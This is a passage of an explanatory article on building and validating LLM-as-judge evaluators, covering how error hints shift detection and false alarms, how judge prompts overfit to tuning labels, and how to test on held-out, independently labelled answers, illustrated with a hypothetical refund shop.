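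Fandina and colleagues tested four judges on 100 new programs, again with planted errors. The judges detected roughly 45 to 53% of the known errors without hints and 63 to 94% with them. Of the issues each judge had reported without hints, only about 45 to 70% reappeared in the explanations it wrote with hints. The researchers conclude that the hints made the judges better at detecting the listed issues but may have narrowed their attention.

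The gain in coverage is hard to interpret. The known errors were only those that the checking program or the unhinted judge had reported, and about half came from the checking program alone. A judge that copied its hints without reading the code would have scored about as well as the unhinted judge. The researchers report no test with false hints, and every program contained errors, so the results can't show whether the judges checked the hints or just repeated them.

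The rediscovery rate has problems too. Nobody confirmed that the issues the unhinted judges reported were real, so some of the lost issues may have been false alarms. The researchers also don't report how many issues reappear when the same judge runs twice without hints, and that number could be low. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng et al., 2025) ran a model five times on explanations with planted errors. The model caught the contradictions every time, but it found only 42% of the omissions at least once, and those in only about two thirds of the runs.

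The two COBOL figures are also hard to reconcile. With hints, the judge based on gpt-oss-120b covered 94.4% of the known errors but repeated only 67% of its own earlier findings. Since those findings made up at least 45% of the known errors, losing a third of them should have limited coverage to roughly 85%. gpt-oss-120b also matched the old findings to the new ones, and it may have missed some matches. The hints probably narrowed the judges' attention, but perhaps by less than the rediscovery rate suggests.

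In a cleaner comparison, Park and colleagues started with sound explanations of moral judgements about images, then removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They had a judge look for errors under three different prompts. In the first, they asked only whether there was an error. In the second, they defined all three error types. In the third, they gave the same definitions and also told the judge to check for a missing premise.

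| Prompt | Sound explanations flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error types | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| All three types defined | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Extra instruction about omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining all three error types improved the judge's results on each of them without adding false alarms. With the extra instruction, the judge found a few more omissions but scored 16 points lower on contradictions and 19 points lower on invented details. Some of those losses may be errors that the judge noticed but labelled as omissions. A pass-or-fail judge would still fail those answers, so the narrowing of the judge's focus could be milder at the refund shop.

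The simplest remedy is to tell the judge that the hints are incomplete. The shop could add this after them:

> Also fail the answer if it has any other serious error, and say what the error is.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that an open question of this kind can work. A judge used checklists to grade reports on security weaknesses in invented cloud systems. Twelve reports left out a real weakness that the checklist writers hadn't anticipated. The judge caught none of these omissions with a handwritten checklist of expected findings, but it caught all twelve with a checklist that asked whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. When a model later rewrote that question as a closed list of expected items, the judge caught only a quarter.

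That judge had a complete inventory of each system to compare with the report. General questions about completeness helped Fox and colleagues' judges of medical notes much less, perhaps because the important facts are harder to pick out in a conversation. The refund judge needs the extra sentence mainly to keep catching the errors it already caught. The store-credit errors are a convenient check because the baseline judge caught 9 of the 11 without a hint. If the judge catches clearly fewer with the two hints, the hints have probably distracted it.

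### A stricter threshold

A list of faults can also make a judge fail good answers. Each item gives the judge another chance to misread a good answer. The judge may also infer from the list that most answers are faulty, and so fail the ones it is unsure about. For example, it might fail a reply that mentions the return fee only in its last sentence, even though any clear mention satisfies the hint.

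In Park and colleagues' test, the extra instruction about omissions raised the false alarm rate from 20% to 50%. If the fee hint had the same effect, the shop's judge would catch about one more of the 9 missing fees and wrongly fail 18 more of the 60 good answers. The fee hint should do better because it is much more specific than "check for a missing premise", but false alarms add up quickly when most answers are good.

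Asgari and colleagues measured over-flagging on answers and summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to a source. A model wrote ten general checks, and the judge failed any answer that didn't meet all of them.

| Checks in the prompt | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% |

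The first three checks helped enough to justify the faithful answers they rejected. The next seven lowered the share of faithful answers that passed by another 36 percentage points, with very little benefit. One of them prohibited conclusions beyond what the source directly supported, and the judge used it to reject about half of the faithful answers to questions. People had accepted those answers because combining several passages requires some inference. When the judge read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful answers, so much of the loss came from letting any single check fail an answer. The checks were also general rather than based on a judge's errors, so hints from error analysis should cause fewer false alarms.

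Over-flagging can also overwhelm the people who read the results. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe this at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Over six months, the company's judges failed 140,000 answers, and a second model couldn't confirm the problem in 94% of them. The team blamed part of this on bulleted lists where any single item could trigger a failure. They rewrote many prompts so that the judge considered the answer as a whole or passed cases that were a matter of opinion. They also chose a model for each judge and often required several runs to agree before failing an answer.

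After MagicSchool revised 21 judges, their flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. The revised judges still caught all 570 blatant failures the team had prepared, but that test doesn't show whether they now miss subtler ones. The team also made the changes together, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown. Real failures were rare in these cases, so false alarms dominated. At the refund shop, by contrast, 20 of the baseline judge's 26 failing verdicts are correct, so the shop can tolerate somewhat more over-flagging.

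Asking a judge to correct an answer may tilt it in a similar way, since the request implies that something needs correcting. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether code met its requirements. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct solutions when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% when it also had to fix any code it rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose only from 26.2% to 36.0%, and a Mistral model rejected fewer correct solutions when it had to explain. These results are at most an analogy for hints, but they are a good reason not to ask the refund judge for a corrected reply.

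The remedy with the most support is to describe answers that resemble the error but should pass. Asgari and colleagues showed a model 48 answers with people's verdicts and the judge's responses to each check. The model then revised the ten checks, adding exemptions for paraphrase, light inference and minor imprecision. On other answers, the judge then passed 71.4% of the faithful ones, up from 42.9%, and still caught 89.3% of the unfaithful ones, down from 91.1%. The refund hints already contain such exemptions, including those for the correct refusal after 30 days and the faulty kettle. If the judge starts failing other good answers, the expert can add an exemption for the pattern they share.

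It can also help to state what a correct answer does before listing what can go wrong. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that a prompt reduced unnecessary rejections by having the model first list what the code must do and then check each item.

Before softening a hint, the expert should reread the answers labeled good that the judge failed, because the labels may be wrong. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the judge failed some answers even though they avoided a planted false claim. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that none were actually false alarms. In 22 cases, the judge had found a different, real error.

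### The balance of worked examples

An expert who adds examples to a hint will naturally choose failures, because error analysis collects them. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the mix of verdicts in the examples tilts a judge. A small Llama model judged answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. Its prompt contained four worked examples, and the number of acceptances among them was one, two or three. The researchers kept the answers fixed, with 200 per dataset, and compared the model's verdicts with a human consensus.

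| Examples accepted | Judge accepts | People accept | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |

These figures are for one of the two datasets, and the other showed the same pattern. On the full test sets, examples skewed towards acceptance inflated measured accuracy by up to 26.8 points, while examples skewed towards rejection left the judge close to the human consensus. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, which the accepting examples reinforced and the rejecting ones had to overcome.

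This is mildly reassuring for a prompt with more failures than passes among its examples, but it doesn't show that a list of failures is harmless. The study used only one small judge, with one set of examples skewed toward accepting and one toward rejecting, and the accepting set also had a different mix of questions. The rejecting set contained an acceptance, so the study didn't test a prompt with only failures. A rule such as "fail any answer that omits the fee" may also affect a judge differently from an example. The evidence is clearer that too many passing examples could make the judge lenient again, so the shop should add near misses in pairs, as it did with the two kettles.

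### Suggestions the judge accepts without checking

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour a conclusion that someone has already suggested. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied it in agentic judges, which can open files, run code or query databases to check another agent's work. They ran each judge without a suggestion, then added a sentence claiming that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then abandoned 11% of its correct verdicts, and Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned 38%.

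In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then deferred to the expert and failed the agent. For the two Claude judges, 67 to 75% of the harmful reversals were of this kind, so more investigation isn't a reliable remedy. On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. This is a particular concern for hints, since they mostly point to failures.

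The prompt's wording made a large difference. In another test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which of seven or nine error types appeared in work that had failed. The judge added 46 to 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked when the prompt asserted that all the types were present, but 22 to 24% when the prompt asked it to verify them. There was no independent record of which types were present, so some of the additions may have been correct, but that wouldn't explain why an assertion had so much more effect than a request to check.

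The COBOL hints are close to an assertion, because each attributes a particular error to a particular program. The refund hints are less risky because they instruct the judge to find the delivery date and count 30 days, without claiming that the answer gets the deadline wrong. The shop should keep that wording. If it later adds a program to check deadlines, "check whether 2 June is the right deadline" is a safer hint than "the deadline is wrong".

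Telling the judge to distrust suggestions prevents many harmful reversals, but it also prevents many helpful ones. Brown and colleagues added a line saying that any earlier verdict might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. Harmful reversals fell from 18% to 5% of correct verdicts, and helpful ones fell from 30% to 12% of wrong verdicts. About a third of the helpful reversals had come from a useful check that the judge had previously skipped. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion reduced harmful reversals only to 16%.

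Using a separate judge for each error type can limit how far a suggestion spreads. The deadline judge would answer one neutral question, "Does this answer count the return period from the order date?", without seeing the checking program's suspicion. The general judge would see neither the question nor the suspicion, and ordinary software would combine the verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt for this kind of judge, which receives one criterion at a time and explains its reasoning before answering true or false. Under this prompt, an answer doesn't need to include every example that a criterion introduces with "such as".

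Brown and colleagues didn't test separate judges, which don't prevent over-flagging by themselves. MagicSchool's judges each looked for a single kind of failure and still produced thousands of false alarms, so a separate deadline judge would need the same near misses as the hint. If the shop shows its judge a program's warnings, the expert can attach false warnings to some correct answers and count how many the judge then marks as failures.

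## How a judge becomes overfitted to the errors that were read

Suppose the shop's expert revises the two hints several times. After each revision, the judge regrades the original 100 answers and the expert compares its verdicts with the labels. Agreement eventually rises from 74% to 90%. Hints that worked perfectly would produce this figure, but much worse hints could too, because the expert wrote and revised them while looking at these same answers.

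A judge overfits when it agrees with people better on the answers used to develop its prompt than it will on new ones. The term comes from machine learning, where models are trained to fit data. The refund judge isn't trained, but *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that choosing among prompts on the same labels inflates agreement even when the model doesn't change. Overfitting can happen in four ways, and testing the judge on new answers doesn't reveal all of them.

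| Cause | At the refund shop | Would the expert's labels on new answers reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that fits particular answers | A clause about one odd phrase fixes one answer | Yes |
| Many versions scored on the same labels | The winning version was partly lucky | Yes |
| Error types that belong to one model or period | A new assistant makes mistakes the hints don't cover | Only if the answers come from the new assistant |
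| Labels that share the hint writer's view | The expert relabels borderline answers to match the hints | No, because the new labels share that view |

### Wording that fits particular answers

Revisions tend to produce overfitted hints that are harder to spot than one that mentions a kettle. Suppose the assistant accepts the return of a lamp and adds "usual costs apply". The judge counts this as a mention of the fee, but the expert doesn't, so the expert adds the clause "'Usual costs apply' is not a clear mention" to the hint. The clause is reasonable, and it raises agreement on the 100 answers by one point. Five such clauses would raise it by five points, but if each phrase turns up in one answer per thousand, all five together would raise agreement on new answers by only half a point.

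Such a clause can also cause errors that the 100 answers don't show. The judge might start failing a clear answer such as "the usual return cost of €5 applies", and the sample may contain no answer like that.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) found that a prompt change can help on one kind of case and hurt on another, though it tested prompts for doing tasks rather than for judging. Adding generic rules to the prompt of a small Qwen 2.5 model raised its passes on data extraction from 4 to 22 out of 30. The same rules cut its passes from 26 to 9 out of 30 on questions it had to answer from supplied sources, with citations. A developer who looked only at extraction would have seen the improvement and missed the damage. With Llama 3, the same rules slightly improved both tasks, so the damage also depended on the model.

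Each task had only 30 cases, up to half of them generated from templates, and the checks for the second task covered only citation marks and expected words. The results also changed between versions of the study. In the first, titled *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, an improved prompt lowered Llama 3's pass rate on extraction from 100% to 90%. In the current version, the full improved prompt raised it from 0 to 28 out of 30, presumably because the newer test is stricter about format. Whether a prompt helps or hurts can therefore depend on which cases a team tests and how it scores them.

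### Many versions scored on the same labels

Agreement on a sample differs from the judge's true agreement by luck. If the true agreement is $p$ and the sample has $n$ labelled answers, the typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 labels and a true agreement of 80%, this is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 50}$, or 5.7 points. One version of the prompt is as likely to be lucky as unlucky. But suppose a team writes ten versions that are all equally good, scores them on the same 50 answers and keeps the best. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner looks better than it is by about

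$$1.54 \times 5.7 \approx 8.7 \text{ points}$$

The team would report nearly 89% agreement for a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time. This figure uses a normal approximation, and the exact binomial calculation gives an inflation of 8.3 points. The next table shows the inflation for other numbers of versions and labels, again with a true agreement of 80%.

| Versions compared | 50 labels | 100 labels | 400 labels |
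|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 points | 2.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 6.6 points | 4.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 8.7 points | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 10.6 points | 7.5 points | 3.7 points |

Real versions of a hint aren't independent. They share most of their wording, so they get mostly the same answers right, and luck that all of them share can't decide which one wins. What matters is how often one version is right where another is wrong. If that happens on a share $d$ of answers for each pair of versions, the inflation for ten versions is roughly

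$$1.54 \times \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Independent versions at 80% would differ on 32% of answers, which gives the 8.7 points again. Versions that differ on 10% give 4.9 points.

If the refund expert compared five equally good versions on the 100 answers, and they differed on 10% of them, picking the highest-scoring version would add about 2.6 points by luck. So selection alone can't explain much of the rise from 74% to 90%. But this estimate holds only if nobody looked at the disagreements between revisions. The expert looked at all of them, so clauses that fit single answers could easily add more than luck does.

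Some published prompt searches show gains no larger than chance would typically produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments by each prompt's accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst. The best prompt beat the original by 1.9 points, while chance would give the best of 36 an average gain of 2.7. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), an optimiser chose among nine prompts on 100 questions and gained 1.3 points, while the median gain from chance was 2.6. The same optimiser gained 6.0 points on a set of maths problems, more than chance would usually produce. Most of that gain carried over to new problems, so a large gain from few versions may well be real.

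Luck can also hide a difference between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts for checking whether sources support a claim. Both got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by more than eight points on 120 held-out examples.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied repeated revision, which is closer to what the refund expert does. They gave a small Qwen model its current instruction for a task and four of its failures, and the model wrote four new versions of the instruction. The system kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of questions, then repeated the process. When the set had 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

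The most relevant runs started with an instruction that already worked well, as a team might when refining a decent hint. On two tasks with 16 questions, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Most rewrites after the first were harmful, and the question sets were too small to distinguish those from the rest.

Hu and Tang also give a formula for how much of the winner's lead over the average version is real. If the versions' true quality has a standard deviation of $s$, and the luck that differs between them has a standard deviation of $e$, the real share is

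$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

When the two are equal, half of the lead is real. In the experiments, only 1 to 51% of the lead was real with 16 questions. The experiments also suggest that a judge that won by luck may block later improvements, though the evidence for this is weaker because they didn't isolate the effect. For example, if the refund judge's 90% includes three points of luck, a revision that is truly two points better will probably score lower, and the expert will discard it.

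### A prompt tuned with one judge

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tuned a judge's prompt by hand on labelled answers, then tested it on new ones. They were studying whether models report facts less faithfully when they don't believe them. Nine models turned lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers. Some facts were true, some were invented, and the researchers made others false by swapping names, dates or places. The judge scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the supplied facts.

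The researchers labelled 540 texts themselves. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge and repeatedly revised its prompt to match those labels and their written guidelines. After finalising the prompt, they labelled another 108 texts and ran five judge set-ups on both samples. The table shows weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size.

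| Judge | 540 tuning texts | 108 held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply, while the other four set-ups did about as well as before with the same prompt. Kochelka and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. This is plausible because the revisions responded to DeepSeek's mistakes on those 540 texts. The other judges had never made those mistakes during tuning, so their agreement was likely to fall less on new texts. Their steady scores also make it unlikely that the new texts were simply harder.

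The main alternative explanation is small-sample noise. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, the drop of 0.205 has a standard error of about 0.09. A drop of a little more than two standard errors would be fairly unusual by chance, but less so for the worst of five results. DeepSeek matched the human score exactly on 54.8% of texts before the drop and 48.1% after, a difference of about seven texts out of 108, which is well within noise.

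Weighted kappa is also sensitive to a few large disagreements, since a score of 1 where people gave a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a one-point miss. DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes disagreed by the full four points, mostly over Upper Sorbian texts, and a handful of such cases among the 108 could account for much of the fall. Randomness between runs can't account for much of it, because rerunning DeepSeek with the same prompt changed its kappa by only 0.024.

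Overfitting seems the likelier explanation, but 108 texts are too few to be sure. DeepSeek was also the weakest judge on the tuning texts, and because the comparison used only the final prompt, it can't show how much DeepSeek gained from the tuning.

The choice of judge mattered a great deal for the study's conclusion. Kimi scored texts based on false facts 0.049 points lower than texts based on true ones, a tiny difference on a scale of 1 to 5. DeepSeek put the difference at 0.177, more than three times as much. With DeepSeek alone, the researchers could have reported that disbelief makes models noticeably less faithful. (DeepSeek may have had this bias before anyone tuned the prompt.)

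The prompt worked better with other judges than with the one used to tune it, but a team shouldn't count on that. Marchenko and Somov took four prompts that had significantly improved results for the worst-served group with one model, and tested them on two other models. None of the gains held, and some turned into significant losses. If the refund shop changes the model behind its judge, it can't assume the 90% still applies.

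### Error types that belong to one model or period

Hints can also fit the evaluated model too closely, even when their wording is general and nobody has compared versions. The refund hints cover errors that one assistant made during the period the shop sampled. Another assistant may get deadlines right but invent exceptions to the policy.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH*, found that families of models fail in characteristic ways. They gave AI agents tasks with missing information and used a language model to help classify more than 3,600 failures. In database tasks, 73 to 93% of the GPT models' tool-use failures involved calling the right tool with the wrong inputs. Claude Opus 4.6's failures mostly involved exploring at length without taking the decisive step. These patterns largely persisted in programming tasks, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed considerably. A hint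 written from the GPT failures might be "check the inputs to each tool", which wouldn't help a judge notice that an agent never ran the final query.

This makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose the shop is choosing between two models for its assistant, and each gives a bad answer 30% of the time. The expert wrote the hints from model A's failures, so the judge catches 85% of A's errors but only 65% of B's. Leaving aside good answers that the judge wrongly fails, the shop sees these failure rates:

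$$\text{A: } 0.30 \times 0.85 = 25.5\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.30 \times 0.65 = 19.5\%$$

Model B looks six points better only because nobody has read its failures. False alarms don't remove the gap if they are equally common for both models. If the judge wrongly fails 10% of each model's good answers, both measured error rates rise by seven points, to 32.5% and 26.5%.

The correction by Lee and colleagues recovers the true failure rate from the judge's recalls, but it works here only if those recalls are measured separately for each model. Dividing 25.5% by 0.85 and 19.5% by 0.65 gives 30% for both models. Dividing both by the average recall of 0.75 gives 34% and 26%, which widens the gap between the models from 6 percentage points to 8.

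The same thing happens over time when a shop replaces its assistant. If A is the old model and B the new one, the reported failure rate drops from 25.5% to 19.5%, and the shop may well believe the assistant has improved even though customers have noticed no difference.

The evaluated answers can also change even when the model stays the same. Kleinkop and colleagues studied judges in use over time by having a judge score 500 turns of shop chatbots' conversations in sequence. At six points, the system could revise the judge's prompt using the human scores so far. In the method most similar to writing hints, a stronger model wrote twelve new scoring rubrics from that feedback, and the system kept the best one, or the old prompt if none was better. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores, for instance from mostly low ones to higher ones.

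The results below are for one variant of this method, with a small GPT model as the judge and low scores first. They are medians over three runs, and error is the average distance from the human score on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Period | Judge's error | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.37 | 58.0% lower |
| Just after the change | 0.66 | 12.1% higher |
| After the next revision | 0.69 | 10.8% lower |
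| End of the sequence | 0.52 | 24.9% lower |

The rewritten rubric went from far better than the original prompt to worse, and later revisions recovered part of the advantage. This looks like overfitting to the early conversations, though Kleinkop and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with it.

The percentages also exaggerate how much the rewritten rubric deteriorated. The original prompt's error, calculated from them, fell from roughly 0.9 before the change to roughly 0.6 after it. The original prompt happened to suit the later conversations better, which accounts for part of the difference between the percentages. The rewritten rubric's own error still rose from 0.37 to 0.66.

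With a Gemma model as the judge, a method that only selected worked examples was more robust, and kept an advantage of about 39% through the change. However, it had been less accurate than the rubrics beforehand. Three runs per condition are too few to rank the methods reliably.

For the refund shop, a similar change might come after Christmas, when customers return presents that somebody else ordered weeks earlier. The model could make more deadline errors, as well as new errors about who receives the refund. The 100 answers from ordinary months contain almost no information about how accurate the judge would be then.

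### Fitting a judge to one test set on purpose

Sometimes it makes sense to fit a judge to particular questions. In *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers usually evaluate new systems on a few standard test sets that rarely change. A judge for such a set needs to work well on those questions but hardly anywhere else.

Their method, Specialist, judges machine translation. People have already marked the errors in several systems' translations of each test sentence. When a new system translates one of these sentences, the judge's prompt includes all the earlier translations of it, with their errors marked. The researchers measured how well the judge's markings matched people's with F1. This score combines the share of true errors found with the share of markings that are correct, and 100 is perfect.

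| Method | F1, 2023 test set | F1, 2024 test set |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET, the best earlier tool | 33.5 | 16.2 |
| Examples from one different sentence | 27.1 | 20.0 |
| Specialist: examples from the same sentence | 51.6 | 35.6 |

The researchers always left out everything from the system under evaluation, so the judge couldn't cheat by using people's markings of the translation it was grading. To check whether the judge was merely copying, they compared it with a simple program that marked every phrase people had marked as an error in the other translations. The program scored 27.6 for English to German and 36.5 for Chinese to English, while Specialist scored 45.7 and 57.5. The judge found errors that appeared in none of the examples, and it didn't mark phrases that were errors in other translations but correct in the new one.

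The method also avoids much of the unfairness between models because its examples come from many systems. In the 2023 data, Specialist beat a prompt with the same number of shuffled examples for every system except the weakest English-to-German one. A new system that fails in a completely new way could still have an advantage, because none of the earlier markings would resemble its errors.

Fitting a judge to its test set is therefore legitimate when the questions stay fixed, the new model's labelled answers stay out of the prompt, and people draw conclusions only about those questions. The refund shop, for example, could ask every new version of its assistant the same 100 customer questions. The expert would mark answers from several versions once, and the judge would use those marks to grade the next version.

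The same judge would poorly estimate how often the assistant fails real customers, because they ask different questions. In the translation results, the score depended heavily on whether the examples came from the sentence being judged. With examples from a different sentence, marked by the same person, it fell to 27.1, below the score of a tool that had no examples.

### Labels that share the hint writer's view

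Specialist fitted the judge to a person as well as to a test set. In the main experiment, the same person marked both the examples and the translation used to score the judge. When Finkelstein and colleagues took the examples from a different professional, F1 fell from 45.7 to 30.8 for English to German and from 57.5 to 38.8 for Chinese to English. With the original person's examples, the judge agreed with that person better than a second group of professionals did, whose F1 scores were 34.9 and 38.7 respectively.

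That could mean the judge had learned either a consistent standard that the other professionals didn't share or one person's habits, such as ignoring small punctuation errors. The judge's agreement with that person can't show which it learned.

At the refund shop, one expert grades the answers, names the error types, writes the hints and decides whether the judge has applied them correctly. Suppose the expert fails an answer as misleading because it says "you have 30 days" without saying when the 30 days start. Later, the expert writes in the deadline hint that stating the length of the period is not an error. The expert then notices that the judge now passes this answer and changes the label to PASS, which raises agreement by one point.

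The new label may be right, and known mistakes in the labels should be corrected, but the extra point comes from the label change rather than the hints. If the expert changes any labels, the shop has to score the baseline prompt against the new labels too. Otherwise, the comparison will favour whichever prompt the expert was reading at the time.

New answers don't solve this problem if the same expert grades them. Kochelka and colleagues discussed unclear texts, extended their guidelines, and updated the scores once more when the guidelines were complete. They then tuned the prompt to follow those guidelines and labelled the held-out texts themselves. Each text had one final label rather than independent labels from several people. Kimi's steady 0.71 is therefore good evidence that its agreement with these researchers carries over to new texts, but it can't show whether other readers would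 give the same scores.

For example, the refund expert might believe that "we'll sort out the postage" clearly mentions the fee, and write that into the hint. The judge will then pass answers that use the phrase, and its agreement with the expert will be high on both old and new answers. A colleague who grades some of these answers from the policy alone, without seeing the hints or the judge's verdicts, might point out that most customers would read the phrase as an offer to pay the postage.

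## Testing the hints on answers nobody used to write them

The refund judge reached 90% agreement on answers that the expert had read while writing and revising the hints. To test how well they work on other answers, the shop needs a held-out set of human-labelled answers that nobody used to write or revise the hints. Running the test takes minutes, and most of the work is choosing and labelling the answers.

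### Setting answers aside

A team that starts with a set of answers should divide it before anyone reads them. *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples per error type. Of these, 10 to 20% can appear in the judge's prompt, 40 to 45% are for tuning, and 40 to 45% are for one final test. Where possible, the tuning and test parts should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures. The low end of the recommended range is too small for this, because a test part with 30 of each needs at least 133 labels in total. *Validate Evaluator* gives the same percentages but asks for only 30 to 50 of each verdict across both parts combined, which leaves perhaps 15 to 25 failures for the test.

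Even 40 failures give only a rough estimate of a judge's failure recall. If the judge catches 36 of them, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%.

*AI Evals* suggests reusing labelled answers from the error analysis. A team can use these answers as examples or for tuning, but has to keep them out of the test set because the hints are based on them.

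The refund shop has already read all 100 of its answers, so it draws 200 new ones at random from the same months for the test. *Validate Evaluator* recommends equal numbers of passes and failures, even if failures are rare. A balanced set measures recall well on both passes and failures, but its agreement and kappa don't apply to the real service. A random sample avoids this problem, and the shop's assistant fails often enough that the sample will include plenty of failures.

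The shop also has to keep variants of one question together. One customer asks "Can I return opened headphones?" and another writes "I've opened my headphones, can I send them back?", and the assistant gives both nearly the same reply. If the expert tuned the hints on one reply and tested them on the other, the test would partly repeat the tuning. The code in *Validate Evaluator* keeps the same proportion of passes and failures in each set but assigns each answer separately, so it can split such pairs. It's safer to group similar questions first and assign whole groups. The shop leaves out any new question that closely resembles one of the first 100.

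*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) applies the same principle to whole topics. An optimiser revised an AI research agent's prompts using 24 validation tasks, and the final test used 500 tasks on 254 topics not used in the optimisation. The agent's average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks. The paper attributes the difference in gains to choosing prompts on so few tasks with a noisy judge.

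### Labelling without seeing the verdicts

The expert grades the 200 answers with the policy and the order records on screen, but without the judge's verdicts, because people tend to drift towards an answer they have already seen.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system. In one case, the system's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged before seeing it, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. When the system was correct, seeing its assessment first made people more accurate. Both effects are a problem when testing an AI judge, because they move the labels towards the verdicts that the labels are meant to check.

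Judging first didn't protect people who could change their minds afterwards. Only 43.2% of them gave the right answer after seeing the wrong assessment, so the shop should save each label before anyone can see the verdict.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this can inflate a model's score. Crowdworkers assigned themes to 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. GPT-4's labels for the same quotes scored an average F1 of 0.47 (out of 1) against the labels of workers who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions didn't save the workers any time. An expert with a written policy is probably harder to sway than crowdworkers on a subjective task, but the shop couldn't tell which labels had shifted.

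The expert also wrote the hints and can't forget them, so a colleague who hasn't read them should grade some of the answers too. If the answers come from several models, hiding the models' names also helps, as Kochelka and colleagues did.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* proposes a stricter final stage, which its researchers haven't yet carried out. Experts would grade independently, without seeing the judges' scores. A judge would stay in use if its agreement with the experts was statistically indistinguishable from their agreement with each other. This rule needs many labels, because with only a few, even a poor judge would be hard to distinguish from an expert.

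### Objections to unaided labels

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay by Dietz, accepts that grading first removes the anchoring problem but argues that it leaves people without support. People are bad at giving a long answer a single score under a complex rubric. Different people read the rubric differently or overlook different things, and their standards drift as they grade. The resulting labels contain human biases as well as random noise, and the work is so tedious that people disengage.

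Dietz prefers to have experts list the pieces of information, or "nuggets", that matter for each request. A language model then searches the answers for these nuggets. This uses the experts' knowledge and spares them from reading hundreds of similar answers.

The objection is strong for long research reports but weaker for the refund assistant, because the expert only has to decide whether a short message complies with a written policy. The shop can also help the expert without revealing a verdict, for example by showing the delivery date beside each question. If the expert writes a sentence explaining each FAIL, the labels are easier to check later. If the expert regrades answers because standards have shifted, that has to happen before the judge runs.

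Nuggets also don't remove the need for labels. Somebody has to write the nuggets for each request, which is hard to do for live customers. The model that searches for them can also make mistakes, and people have to grade answers independently to find out how often it does. But Dietz is right that one person's unexamined labels are an unreliable standard. If the expert and the colleague often disagree, the shop should settle the policy before it tests any hints.

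### Freezing the hints and testing once

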